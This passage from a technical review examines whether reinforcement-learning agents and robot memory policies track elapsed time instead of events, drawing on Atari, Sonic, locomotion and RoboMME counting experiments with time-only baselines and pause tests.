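Among the runs that learned to deliver soup, all of those with a 125-unit LSTM and 94% of those with a 256-unit CTRNN also learned to sort it by cooking time. Only 8% of the CNN runs did, even though Deverett and colleagues' memoryless gaze agent had learned to reproduce intervals. One likely reason is that the cook has to return to the oven to collect the soup, so its position then is a poor guide to how long it has waited, while the gaze agent never had to go back before finishing its trial.

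In this task, the ready signal indicates when to collect the soup, and the cooking time determines where to deliver it. The two cues never conflict over the same action, here or in any other Chronocooked task, so an agent that collects and delivers the soup correctly hasn't shown which cue it would follow if they did. It may not even be using the signal, because early attempts carry no penalty, and an agent that ignored the signal and kept trying the oven would also collect the soup on time. To create a conflict between the cues, a designer could penalize early attempts, show the signal at the same step throughout training, and then move it to a different step in a test.

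A task with several ovens suggests that timing from an outside event can be harder than timing from the agent's own action. The agent switched on one oven, and the environment switched on the others at random times. Agents learned to sort the soup in 79% of cases on average with two ovens, but in only about 25% with three. With three ovens, they did best on the one they had started themselves. When all three ovens came on together, 56% of the runs reached the training target, compared with none when the starting times were random.

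This may matter for the alarm example because a count from a fixed starting point may be easier to learn than a separate count from each event. If so, agents would be more likely to learn the step-count policy when both ways of counting earn the same reward. But Pednekar and colleagues did not give agents that choice.

### Being able to keep time and relying on it by accident

Most of these experiments reward agents for timing something correctly, so they show that agents can keep time, but not that an agent would use time by accident when it could have reacted to an event. Deverett and colleagues' agent, for example, had to measure the interval between the cues because no other signal indicated when to look at the target.

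The fixed-interval oven task comes closer, because constant checking would have earned as much reward as waiting. If the LSTM agents did wait, they learned to keep time even though the reward didn't require it. But nothing showed when the soup was ready, so the agents had no event to react to instead of keeping time.

Finding a clock inside an agent also does not prove that the agent acts on it. Lin and colleagues' memory task required no timekeeping, yet the agents' networks tracked elapsed time during the delay. In another task, agents had to say which of two stimuli had lasted longer, and the researchers could read the elapsed time from the network equally accurately before correct and incorrect answers.

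An experiment can show that an agent relies on time by accident only if the agent could do the task without relying on time. Zhang and An gave their robot such a task, since it could have counted repetitions instead.

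## How well can an agent perform using time alone?

On Zhang and An's task, a robot that counts repetitions and one that tracks elapsed time can get the same score, as long as nothing interrupts them. A designer can check for this problem before training an agent by finding how well a policy could do if it knew only the elapsed time. If such a policy does almost as well as one that sees everything, a good score on the task is no evidence that an agent reacts to events.

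### Why training does not penalize a clock

The step-count policy earns the same reward as the alarm policy, so reinforcement learning does not penalize it. Learning from demonstrations has a similar weakness. In the demonstrations that Zhang and An examined, elapsed time alone gave the right repetition count 80% or 89% of the time, depending on the task.

In the alarm example, time replaces observation for a single decision. In a fully predictable task, it can replace observation for all of them. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that always start in the same state x₀ and then follow the rule

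x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here u(t) is the agent's action at step t, and f involves no randomness, so the actions taken so far determine the current state. If we run the best possible policy once and record its actions, an agent that replays them will pass through the same states and earn the same reward without observing anything.

A policy that follows a list of actions fixed in advance, one for each timestep, is called open-loop. A closed-loop policy uses observations. Eberhard and colleagues give the example of swinging a pendulum upright, which an open-loop policy can do perfectly if nothing disturbs the pendulum. Open-loop policies can also be easier to find, because the search needs only one action per timestep instead of one for every possible state. But they can't respond to anything unpredictable, so relying on a clock reduces reward only if the agent has to respond to something that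 the time does not predict.

### The time-only baseline

The time-only baseline is the score of a policy that receives no information except the time. Its highest possible value is

J_time = the maximum, over all lists of actions a(0), a(1), …, a(T−1), of the expected return

Suppose the agent in the alarm example earns 1 point for leaving exactly two steps after the alarm, and nothing otherwise. If the alarm always sounds at step 50, J_time is 1, which is also what an agent that listens for the alarm earns. If the alarm sounds at step 20, 50 or 80 with equal probability, the best fixed departure step is correct in a third of episodes, so J_time falls to ⅓, while an agent that listens still earns 1.

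A high time-only score means that success on the task cannot show whether an agent reacts to events. It does not mean that any particular agent relies on elapsed time. An agent trained with the alarm at step 50 may be responding to the alarm, but the time-only score cannot show this because it depends only on the task. Finding out requires testing the agent itself.

A low score is also easy to misread. If the agent starts each episode at a random spot in the room, a fixed list of moves would often walk it into a wall, so the time-only score would be poor. But an agent that can see the room and count steps could still find the door, leave at step 52 and ignore the alarm. A better baseline for this task would be a new agent trained with the alarm silenced, a timer added and all other observations unchanged. If that agent does as well as the original, the task does not require hearing the alarm.

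*See to Reach, Feel to Grasp* (2026) includes a baseline that uses time alone for only one decision, when a robot should start to lift an object. The robot's hand grasps objects without seeing them, and the robot normally starts to lift when a learned score indicates that the grasp is ready. The baseline uses the same trained hand policy but starts to lift 5 seconds after the grasp begins, whatever the score. Since only the trigger differs, the difference in success rates measures what the score adds to a timer.

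### Memorized moves in Atari games

Atari games show how far memorization can go. The original Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on its games. Each game began in the same state, and the same moves always produced the same result. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this:

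1. It stores every sequence of moves it has tried, with the rewards, as a branching tree.
2. It works backward from the ends of the branches to find the best total available from each point.
3. It plays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random move to open a new branch.

The game always responds to the same moves in the same way, so the Brute needs to try each move only once at each point in the tree. It also records the screens it has seen, but these add no information because the earlier moves determine them. It never learns to respond to similar screens with similar moves.

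The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, which learns to play from the screen image. They ran both on the original deterministic games and on versions with sticky actions, where each step has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous move instead of using the new one. The table shows average scores over the last 100 episodes of a 50-million-frame training run.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
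|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the deterministic games, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* but scored lower in the other three. Machado and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison, run under different rules, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

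A fixed list of moves can score about 32 in the deterministic version of *Freeway*, although the Brute's search found only a score of 1.1. DQN averaged 32.2 in that version, where replaying the moves from any of its games would have reproduced that game's score. The Brute's low score is therefore not evidence that a player has to watch the screen. Any search for a good time-only policy gives only a lower bound on J_time, so it is worth also recording a trained agent's actions and replaying them without using the screen.

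With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score, while DQN lost at most 11%. A repeated move takes the game off the Brute's stored sequence, often into a situation it has never recorded. The Brute lost this much even though it had been adapted to estimate probabilities so that it could run in a random game.

The same paper reproduces results from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), who compared two versions of an agent produced by simulated evolution. The version trained with some randomness scored lower on the deterministic games but held up better when the researchers added mild disturbances, so deterministic scores alone would have favored the more fragile agent.

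### What no-op starts and sticky actions change

Sticky actions and no-op starts are two common ways to discourage memorization in Atari games. A no-op start begins each episode with a random number of idle steps, usually up to 30. This varies when events occur relative to the agent's first action, whereas sticky actions randomly vary the effects of the agent's choices throughout the episode.

Suppose the alarm sounds 50 steps after the game begins, but the environment idles for n steps before the agent takes control. The alarm then comes at the agent's step 50 − n, which can be anywhere from 20 to 50. An agent that counts only its own steps can no longer predict it. But the alarm still sounds at the game's step 50, so an agent can predict it from an on-screen timer or anything else that changes steadily from the start of the game. The intervals between events also stay the same. If the alarm's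 schedule begins only when the agent takes control, no-op starts don't affect the timing.

No-op starts also leave the game deterministic once play begins. With at most 31 starting points, an agent could recognize which one it got and replay the moves it memorized for that start. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well under no-op starts, and the idle steps make no difference in *Freeway*.

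Sticky actions delay some of the agent's moves. If the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous move at each step, a new move takes effect at once 75% of the time, one step late about 19% of the time, and later still about 6% of the time. Over a long game, these delays change where the agent ends up, so it can no longer tell its position from the step number. But *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for random environments, points out that sticky actions affect only the parts of the game that the agent's actions can influence. The agent can't influence the alarm, so it still sounds at step 50.

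Sticky actions don't put the step-count policy at a disadvantage in the alarm example. The agent stays put until step 52, and repeating "stay" has the same result as choosing it again. Stickiness can first cause a delay when the agent tries to leave, but it delays an agent that waits for the alarm just as often, so the two policies still earn the same expected reward.

Machado and colleagues also discuss random frame skips, in which each action lasts a random number of frames. The number of decisions the agent makes before a scheduled event then varies, but only slightly. If each action lasts two, three or four frames with equal probability, an event at frame 300 comes after about 100 decisions, usually between 97 and 103.

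| Method | Link it breaks | Links it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| No-op starts | Between the agent's own step count and the game's schedule | Between the game's clock and its events, and between one event and the next |
| Sticky actions | Between the time and the results of the agent's moves | Between the time and events that happen whatever the agent does |
| Random frame skips | Between the number of decisions and the game's schedule, but only slightly | Between the frame number and events that happen whatever the agent does |

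The researchers recommended sticky actions as the standard because they discourage memorized play throughout the episode and barely affect agents that don't rely on it. Sticky actions work well against memorized play, but they don't solve the problem of an alarm that always sounds at the same time.

### Playing *Sonic* from the scoreboard

Memorized moves can sometimes work despite random disturbances. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark. Because scripts often do well in deterministic games, the benchmark requires a form of sticky actions, in which each action lasts four frames and has a 25% chance of starting one frame late. The paper also tested an algorithm called JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge), which doesn't use the screen at all. It explores with a simple script, records the average reward of each action sequence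 it tries, and replays the best sequences more and more often.

After a million steps of practice per level, JERK averaged 1,904 points on the 11 test levels. PPO, which could see the screen, averaged 1,489. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, averaged 2,749, and human players averaged 7,438. Nichol and colleagues attribute JERK's lead over PPO to its perfect memory and tailored exploration. The scoring probably helped too, because the agent earns points for any progress to the right. A slightly late jump therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a run, and averaging favors sequences that tolerate delays. Since JERK scored this well without seeing the screen, a score of 1,900 on this benchmark isn't evidence that an agent uses it.

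The scoreboard experiment by Song and colleagues used the same benchmark, with a training target of 5,000 points. The agent that reached this target from the scoreboard alone could see more than a timer, because the scoreboard also shows the player's score and the number of rings collected. When the ring count goes up, the agent can tell that it has just touched a ring. The timer starts from zero in all 47 training levels, so the agent can't use it to identify the level. The agent must have learned moves that work reasonably well across many levels, or used the rest of the scoreboard to tell the levels apart. Covering everything but the timer would distinguish between these explanations.

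When the researchers covered the panel during training, the two networks' scores on unseen levels rose by about two and three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40 points. But the scores stayed far below the 5,000 points the agents reached in training, so the agents were also overfitting to something else. One candidate is the background, because clouds and textures slide backward as the character runs forward. The researchers' maps showed that these also influenced the agent.

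### Walking without looking

Simulated robots can also do well with very little information. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made five simulated bodies walk, run or swim using only sine waves. The target position of joint i at time t is

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The numbers aᵢ and bᵢ set the size and center of the swing, and φᵢ sets how far the joint is ahead of or behind the others. The phase θᵢ(t) advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. Nothing in the formula depends on what the robot senses, so a computer could work out every target in advance. A search algorithm tuned the dozen or so numbers by trying different settings and comparing total rewards.

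The table compares the oscillators with PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), a learning method that reuses stored experience. Each method was limited to one million steps, except in the last column.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
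| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators performed about as well as PPO overall and worse than SAC on every task except Swimmer. The published PPO results for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the margin of error, so one is probably a copying mistake. The gap to SAC is an imprecise measure of how much sensing helps, because tripling the search budget raised the oscillators' scores by at least 65% on four tasks, and sine waves are only a small subset of the possible open-loop policies.

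Raffin and colleagues then interfered with one of the robots' sensors, by adding noise or by making it report a constant value. The oscillators were unaffected, but the learned agents performed worse, and SAC's performance declined rapidly. When the researchers trained SAC with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the sensor and still did well. The ordinary SAC agent was therefore highly sensitive to an input it didn't need. An agent can depend heavily on its observations even on a task where time alone is enough for a respectable score, so the baseline's score doesn't show what a given agent uses.

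Random pushes, by contrast, lowered the oscillators' scores too, because the oscillators could not detect a push and correct for it. The researchers pushed the robots in random directions, with a 5% chance at each step.

Steady walking is a weak test of whether a robot reacts to events, because very little happens that requires a reaction when nothing pushes the robot. The robot is rewarded mainly for moving forward, the ground doesn't change, and a gait that works in the first second usually works in the tenth. Random pushes add events that the robot can't predict.

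The oscillators still had some feedback, because a standard motor controller compared each joint's target with its actual position and adjusted the force accordingly. The researchers treat this controller as part of the environment, as is usual on real robots. They suggest that additional sine waves could replace it, but they did not test this.

### Blind baselines from 2025 and 2026

Some recent robotics benchmarks replay recorded demonstrations without observations, mainly to check the recordings. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, restored each demonstration's starting state and repeated its actions exactly. Of 4,112 demonstrations, 3,222 (78%) succeeded again. Success tended to be lower in tasks with sustained or repeated contact, where tiny differences in the simulation can grow. The demonstrations released for these tasks all passed this test, so each can succeed without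 observations if its starting state is known. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) ran 40 replays of one recording of a humanoid robot moving a plate, and all of them succeeded.

These results show that once a simulated episode has begun, often nothing happens that the agent needs to react to. They don't mean that a time-only policy would succeed 78% of the time, because each recording started from its own original state, while a policy in use has to handle a new one.

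A policy can also score highly while hardly reacting to the scene. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested robot policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular benchmark whose test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. When they removed the bottle the robot was supposed to pick up, the robot still reached for the usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made almost the same movements as before. But the policies may not have been using time, because a policy that can observe its own arm can follow a memorized path using the arm's position alone.

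A physical experiment shows that the design of the time-only baseline can change the conclusion. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained agents to control the rotation of a cylinder in a channel of flowing water, some to increase the drag on the cylinder and others to reduce it. They gave some agents live measurements of the flow and withheld them from others. They also replayed the actions of the fully informed agents without any observations.

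| Method | Drag when increasing it | Drag when reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that observes the flow | +25.5% | −32.4% |
| Blind replay of that agent's actions | +23.2% | −32.1% |
| Agent trained without flow observations | +1.8% | −31.4% |
| Fixed sine wave | +26.6% | −29.7% |

Blind replay did almost as well as the live agent, and a fixed sine wave did slightly better at increasing drag. So good open-loop policies exist for both tasks, even though the flow is chaotic. But none of the 10 agents trained without flow observations learned to increase drag, even with access to the drag measurement and the motor's speed. This is probably because drag usually falls when the cylinder starts to move, even if it later rises, so early attempts look like failures. A designer who relied only on agents trained with less information would have wrongly concluded that increasing drag requires watching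 the flow. Replaying a successful agent's actions avoids this mistake. But successful replay doesn't mean that observations were useless in training, since here they allowed the agent to discover the policy.

A designer can also lower the time-only score by making the right action depend on what the event reveals. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested AI models that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In each trial, a prompt appeared after 750 milliseconds and showed which of three keys to press, and the agent had to press that key before the prompt vanished. An agent that timed its press perfectly but could not read the prompt would be right only a third of the time.

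Dong and colleagues' open-loop baseline, which committed to its actions before the prompt appeared, scored zero in all 84 trials. They present this as evidence that timing alone was not enough, but the baseline was evidently too slow to press a key while the prompt was up. Well-timed guesses should have produced about 28 successes and 56 wrong key presses, and the baseline produced neither. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what a fast agent could have achieved by timing.

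Even when the right key depends on the prompt, an agent could use the clock to decide when to look. The researchers tested for this by varying the delay between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. The system they designed, which prepares a response to each possible prompt in advance, still succeeded in 36 of 42 trials.

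## Do robot policies that seem to count events really count them?

Robot policies that seem to count events often do not. Zhang and An's robot treated idle time as progress, and removing the time stamps from its memory did not fix this, because the memory still filled with images during idle stretches. Policies with other kinds of memory were sometimes less prone to this error, but most had other weaknesses.

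### The counting tasks and the robot's memory

Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMME*, introduced 16 simulated tasks that a robot arm can't solve from its current view alone. Zhang and An concentrated on two of them:

- PickXtimes is the cube-moving task described earlier, with one to five repetitions before the button press.
- In SwingXtimes, the robot moves a cube from one target to another and back again, up to three times, and finishes with the same button press.

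The scene looks much the same before the second pick as before the third, so the robot has to remember how far through the task it is.

Dai and colleagues also built 14 policies by adding different kinds of memory to the same vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The best policy overall uses a memory called FrameSamp, which holds 32 images spaced evenly over the episode so far. The images are 10 steps apart at step 310 and 20 steps apart at step 620. Each image carries a time stamp that encodes its step number. This policy succeeded in 87% of PickXtimes episodes and 92% of SwingXtimes episodes, compared with 43% and 36% for the same model without memory.

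The policies learned by imitating 100 demonstrations of each task. A program generated the demonstrations by moving the arm through planned positions, with small random errors that it then corrected, and the researchers discarded failed attempts. The demonstrations therefore run at a steady pace. Only one of the 100 PickXtimes demonstrations contains a pause, which lasts 12 steps (0.6 seconds).

Zhang and An tested how well the number of completed repetitions can be predicted from the step number alone. At each step of a demonstration, they guessed the most common count at that step in other demonstrations. The guesses were right 89% of the time on PickXtimes and 80% on SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the most common count overall. Those demonstrations were scripted, but the method also worked on two sets of recordings of people operating real robots, where it was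 right 92% and 93% of the time for demonstrations with three repetitions. Accuracy fell to 62% across all the tasks in one of those sets, where the pace was less regular.

To find out whether a policy had learned to use the time, the researchers had to change the timing of its episodes.

### Pauses, fidgets and empty grasps

Zhang and An interrupted the robot twice per episode, after 48 and 160 steps of its own work. In the basic version, the robot held still for 100 steps, or 5 seconds. They also tried null events in which the robot moved. In a fidget, the wrist rolled back and forth for 5 seconds, and in an air-grasp, the gripper closed on nothing above the cube and returned to where it started. A fourth version replaced the two long pauses with short stops at random times, about seven per episode and 8 seconds in all.

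They ran each null event in two conditions. In the visible condition, its images entered the memory as usual. In the hidden condition, they withheld the images and stopped the time stamps. The table shows successes out of 50 episodes.

| Null event | PickXtimes, visible | PickXtimes, hidden | SwingXtimes, visible | SwingXtimes, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | – | 44 | – |
| Two 5-second pauses | 16 | 45 | 10 | 47 |
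| Two 5-second fidgets | 16 | 46 | 10 | 45 |
| Two air-grasps | not used | not used | 23 | 47 |
| Random short stops | 20 | 46 | 17 | 45 |

The air-grasp is missing for PickXtimes because the gripper often closed around the cube it had just released, so the event did change something. Fidgets also sometimes nudged a cube the robot was holding. But in the 17 PickXtimes episodes where the fidget moved nothing in either condition, the robot succeeded 6 times with the fidget visible and 17 times with it hidden.

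The failures must come from what the interval added to the robot's memory, because success recovered in the hidden condition, where the physical event is the same. If the interruption caused failures physically, for example by leaving the arm in an awkward position or giving the cube time to slip, they would have occurred in the hidden condition too.

With 5-second pauses, all 34 failures on PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 on SwingXtimes were early button presses, which Zhang and An call "phantom progress". This pattern shows that the memory overestimated progress, because general confusion would have caused more varied failures, such as dropping the cube or making too many repetitions. On PickXtimes, the robot succeeded in all 16 episodes that called for one repetition and in none of the 34 that called for more. When only one repetition is needed, the first natural chance to press the button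 is also the right one, so an inflated estimate of progress does no harm.

The robot had not simply learned to press the button after a pause. When Zhang and An paused it once after step 48, before it had finished its first repetition, it still completed all 16 one-repetition episodes correctly. When they paused it once after step 300 instead, it succeeded in 25 of the 26 episodes that needed one or two repetitions, most of which were nearly over by then, but in only 1 of the 24 that needed more. So a pause caused failures only when the robot still had to decide later whether to stop.

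Very short pauses were harmless. Two half-second pauses left success at 43 and 45 of 50, while two 1.5-second pauses cut it to 24 and 21. Lengthening the pauses beyond 5 seconds did not reduce success further, probably because the robot was already stopping at the first opportunity after its estimate went wrong.

### Speeding up and slowing down the clock

If the policy judges its progress by the time, then changing only the time stamps should change when it stops. Zhang and An multiplied the stamp on every stored image by a constant, without adding pauses or altering the images. The results on PickXtimes were:

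| Stamps multiplied by | Successes out of 50 | Early presses | Extra repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 3 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 47 | not recorded | not recorded |
| 1.1 | 38 | 12 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 32 | 0 |

The robot stopped early when its clock ran fast and carried on too long when it ran slow. Random confusion would not make the direction of the error depend on the clock's speed. The effect was less symmetrical on SwingXtimes, where halving the timestamps cut success from 44 to 20, mostly through extra swings. Multiplying them by 1.5 cut it only to 37, a drop that could be due to chance.

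Unfamiliar stamps can't explain the slow clock's effect, because halved stamps stay within the range the policy saw in training. The researchers also froze the clock. Once the memory was full, they overwrote its stamps with those of an ordinary training episode of fixed length, so the apparent time never changed. When the clock was frozen at about the time one repetition takes, the policy did too many repetitions in all 24 PickXtimes episodes that called for three or more. When it was frozen at about the time four repetitions take, the policy pressed early in all 18 episodes that called for three or four.

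### Does the policy measure a pause or count it?

The early presses after a pause might occur because the policy responds to elapsed time, or because it treats the pause as one completed repetition, however long the pause lasted.

Five-second pauses can't distinguish a policy that follows the clock from one that counts an interruption as a repetition. On PickXtimes, the released policy usually pressed the button at about step 424 when the task called for two repetitions, step 579 for three, and step 852 for five. Suppose the task calls for three repetitions and the policy pauses twice, for 100 steps each time. After the second repetition, it is at about step 424 + 200 = 624. A policy that follows the clock presses the button then because it is past the usual step 579. A policy that counts the interruption as a repetition also presses then, because two repetitions plus the interruption make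 three.

Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps. A one-repetition episode usually ends at about step 279, so after the first repetition the episode is now at about step 879, which is later than the policy usually presses for any number of repetitions up to five. A policy that follows the clock should therefore press after at most one repetition, whereas a policy that counts the interruption as one repetition should stop only one short of the required number.

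Zhang and An ran this test on a policy they had trained themselves with the same stamped memory. They looked at early presses in episodes that called for at least three repetitions, because both explanations predict the same early press when an episode calls for only two. After two 15-second pauses, 34 of 36 early presses came after at most one repetition. After two 1.5-second pauses, 20 of 23 came just one repetition short. Both cases had the same number of pauses, so the policy must have been responding to their length.

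The researchers originally planned to judge this test by the timing of the presses, which gave a mixed result. They decided only afterwards that the number of repetitions was a better measure. They then committed to that measure before repeating the long-pause test on new episodes, where all 29 presses came after a single repetition. The second test is much stronger evidence because they could no longer choose the measure to suit the result.

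### Why removing the time stamps does not help

An earlier result suggested that even if time stamps cause the failure, removing them might not be enough to prevent it. When Zhang and An let the stamps advance over two 5-second pauses but kept the images out of memory, success on PickXtimes fell to 17, about as low as with an ordinary visible pause. When they instead stored the images and froze the stamps, success still fell to 25.

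They therefore trained two policies from the same starting point, identical except that one had no time stamps. The table shows successes out of 50.

| Condition | PickXtimes, stamped | PickXtimes, unstamped | SwingXtimes, stamped | SwingXtimes, unstamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No null event | 41 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
| Stamps multiplied by 1.5 | 19 | 44 | – | – |
| Two 5-second pauses, visible | 17 | 21 | 10 | 14 |
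| Two 5-second pauses, hidden | 38 | 44 | 38 | 46 |

Without interruptions, the unstamped policy did just as well as the stamped one, and, as expected, changes to the clock did not affect it. But visible pauses hurt it almost as much as they hurt the stamped policy. Hiding the pauses restored its success. The stamped policy recovered only partly on SwingXtimes, rising from 10 to 38 instead of to 48, and Zhang and An could not find out why.

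The unstamped policy still fails because its memory takes images at equal intervals of time. Suppose the robot has worked for 450 steps and paused for 200. The 32 images now cover 650 steps, and about 10 of them show the robot doing nothing. Three controls tested whether these idle images cause the harm:

- The researchers replaced every image from the pauses with the last image before the first pause. Success stayed low, at 17 on PickXtimes and 13 on SwingXtimes, so the particular pose in the idle images does not matter.
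- They removed the pauses but kept only the images of real work that would have survived them, repeating some to fill the 32 slots. Success stayed high, at 38 and 48, so the robot does not fail merely because it has fewer distinct images of its work.
- They again removed the pauses, but inserted two blocks of identical images where the pauses would have been. Two idle images in total did no harm (45 and 47 successes), six did little or none (37 and 43), and twelve cut success to 24 and 23.

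The damage therefore depends on how much of the memory shows nothing happening. The researchers do not know which feature of those images the policy uses. They found that a simple linear formula could accurately estimate elapsed time from the unstamped memory, but this does not show that the policy itself estimates elapsed time.

The two policies may also make different errors after a pause. In SwingXtimes episodes that called for three swings, two 5-second pauses made the stamped policy press after one swing in 19 of its 21 early presses. The unstamped policy pressed after two swings in all 14 of its early presses, as though it had counted the pauses as about one swing. The contrast was weaker when Zhang and An retrained both policies from a different random seed (10 of 12 against 5 of 8). Tests with longer pauses did not settle whether the unstamped policy measures a pause's length.

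Idle images can also lower success for reasons unrelated to progress. In RouteStick, another of the 16 tasks, the robot watches a video of a route around some sticks and then has to follow it. The video shares the 32 slots with images of the robot's own work, so the idle images from a long pause push most of it out. Visible pauses cut success from 33 to 7, while it was 36 with hidden pauses. Giving the video only the few slots it would keep during a pause cut success to 4, even though the robot never paused. Reserving the video's usual slots during a real pause restored success to 32. Changing the time stamps had no effect on this task. A drop in success after a pause therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is using a clock, and the direction of the errors matters too.

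### Memories that store images by other rules

The memory index is the rule that determines which moments enter the memory and their order. If this rule causes the problem, memories with different rules should fail under different null events. Zhang and An tested the other policies that Dai and colleagues had released, without retraining them. The pauses in this comparison lasted 15 seconds and the fidgets 5 seconds. The first three rows use the same FrameSamp memory but feed it into the network in different ways.

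| Memory | What enters it | PickXtimes: none / pause / fidget | SwingXtimes: none / pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrameSamp, main version | Images at equal time intervals | 47 / 16 / 16 | 44 / 12 |
| FrameSamp, second version | Images at equal time intervals | 44 / 14 / 17 | 49 / 11 |
| FrameSamp, third version | Images at equal time intervals | 33 / 11 / 20 | 43 / 10 |
| TokenDrop | Parts of images that change | 39 / 30 / 21 | 45 / 27 |
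| Key images | Images chosen around sub-goals | 38 / 39 / 38 | 24 / 23 |
| Text | Written sub-goals | 46 / 48 / 47 | 1 / 2 |
| Recurrent | A running summary of recent images | 23 / 22 / 25 | 17 / 16 |
| No memory | Nothing | 18 / 19 / 20 | 15 / 13 |

TokenDrop keeps the parts of images whose pixels change. Few pixels change when the robot is still, so pauses hurt this policy less than they hurt the FrameSamp policies. Fidgeting changes many pixels without advancing the task, and it hurt the policy more than pausing did.

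The two sub-goal memories record progress in steps such as "pick up the cube for the second time". On PickXtimes, neither pauses nor fidgets affected them, and they solved most episodes that required at least two repetitions. This makes them the most convincing examples of policies that track completed repetitions. But on SwingXtimes, the key-image policy did poorly even without interruptions, and the text policy almost always failed. The key-image policy could also treat a failed attempt as progress. When the gripper closed on empty air and did not return to its starting position, success fell from 38 to 27.

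The policies in the last two rows succeeded in almost every episode that called for one repetition and in very few that called for more. Their results look stable because they could hardly count even without a pause, so a pause had little to disrupt.

Ranking these policies by an ordinary benchmark score would be misleading. FrameSamp's main version beats the key-image policy on both tasks when nothing interrupts the robot, but with two 15-second pauses, the key-image policy wins on both, 39 to 16 and 23 to 12.

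### Two policies that fit the pattern less neatly

Zhang and An also tested two policies from other research groups. Both add to their memory continually, and their results were harder to predict from the memory index. The table shows successes out of 50, with 5-second pauses and fidgets.

| Policy and task | No null event | Pause, hidden | Pause, visible | Fidget, hidden | Fidget, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
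| SimpleMemVLA, PickXtimes | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 38 |
| SimpleMemVLA, SwingXtimes | 49 | 48 | 36 | 49 | 33 |
| LTM-π, PickXtimes | 50 | 50 | 7 | 50 | 15 |
| LTM-π, SwingXtimes | 50 | 31 | 9 | 32 | 10 |

The policy in *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) receives the last 60 seconds of video at two images per second, with the time written beside the images. It first writes a sentence describing what it is doing, then chooses its movements.

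There is good evidence that this policy uses the events in the video. In a PickXtimes episode, Yin and colleagues blanked out the part of the video showing one completed pick. The policy's sentence changed from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made one extra pick. Blanking out a similar stretch without a pick changed nothing. Both edits left the elapsed time unchanged, so it cannot explain the difference.

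Yet the same policy succeeded 12 fewer times on PickXtimes and 16 fewer times on SwingXtimes when fidgets were added, mostly because it pressed too early. After a fidget, its sentence sometimes referred to the second swing before the first was finished. These findings are compatible, because a policy can recognize a completed pick and still mistake other movements for progress.

The written times also matter in at least some tasks. When Yin and colleagues set them all to zero, a policy of the same design got much worse at pressing a button a specified number of times, but not at a task that required remembering where a block had been covered. The written times may help the policy tell one press from the next, so the result does not show that it estimates its progress from elapsed time.

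LTM-π did much worse. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LTM*, designed its memory to store one token for each pair of consecutive images. Each token is a short list of numbers describing what changed between the two images, and the tokens have an order but no time stamps. Pauses cut success on PickXtimes from 50 to 7, although Zhang and An had expected them to do little harm, since nothing changes while the robot is still. A pause of 100 steps adds 100 tokens even if each records almost no change, and the policy apparently treats a longer memory as more progress.

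Sun and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the tokens with fixed random ones, which carried no information about past events but still increased in number at every step. This version succeeded in 74% of PickXtimes episodes and 98% of SwingXtimes episodes, compared with 100% and 93% for the full policy and 32% and 42% for a version without any such tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute the success of the random tokens to cues about elapsed time and progress through the task. The random-token version resembles a time-only baseline, except that it also received the current image. The results suggest that the content of the memory helps on PickXtimes but is hardly needed on SwingXtimes.

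They also report that adding this memory raised the success rate on a counting task with a real robot from 11.25% to 82.5%. If every trial ran at the usual pace, the improvement could come from counting, timing or both.

When the null events were hidden, LTM-π succeeded only 31 or 32 times on SwingXtimes, and every failure was an extra swing. The hidden condition is therefore an imperfect baseline for this policy, but making the events visible caused far more failures, mostly from too few swings.

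### Training with pauses

Zhang and An tried two possible fixes. They put pauses into the demonstrations so that elapsed time would predict progress less well, and they changed the memory index so that idle stretches would never enter the memory.

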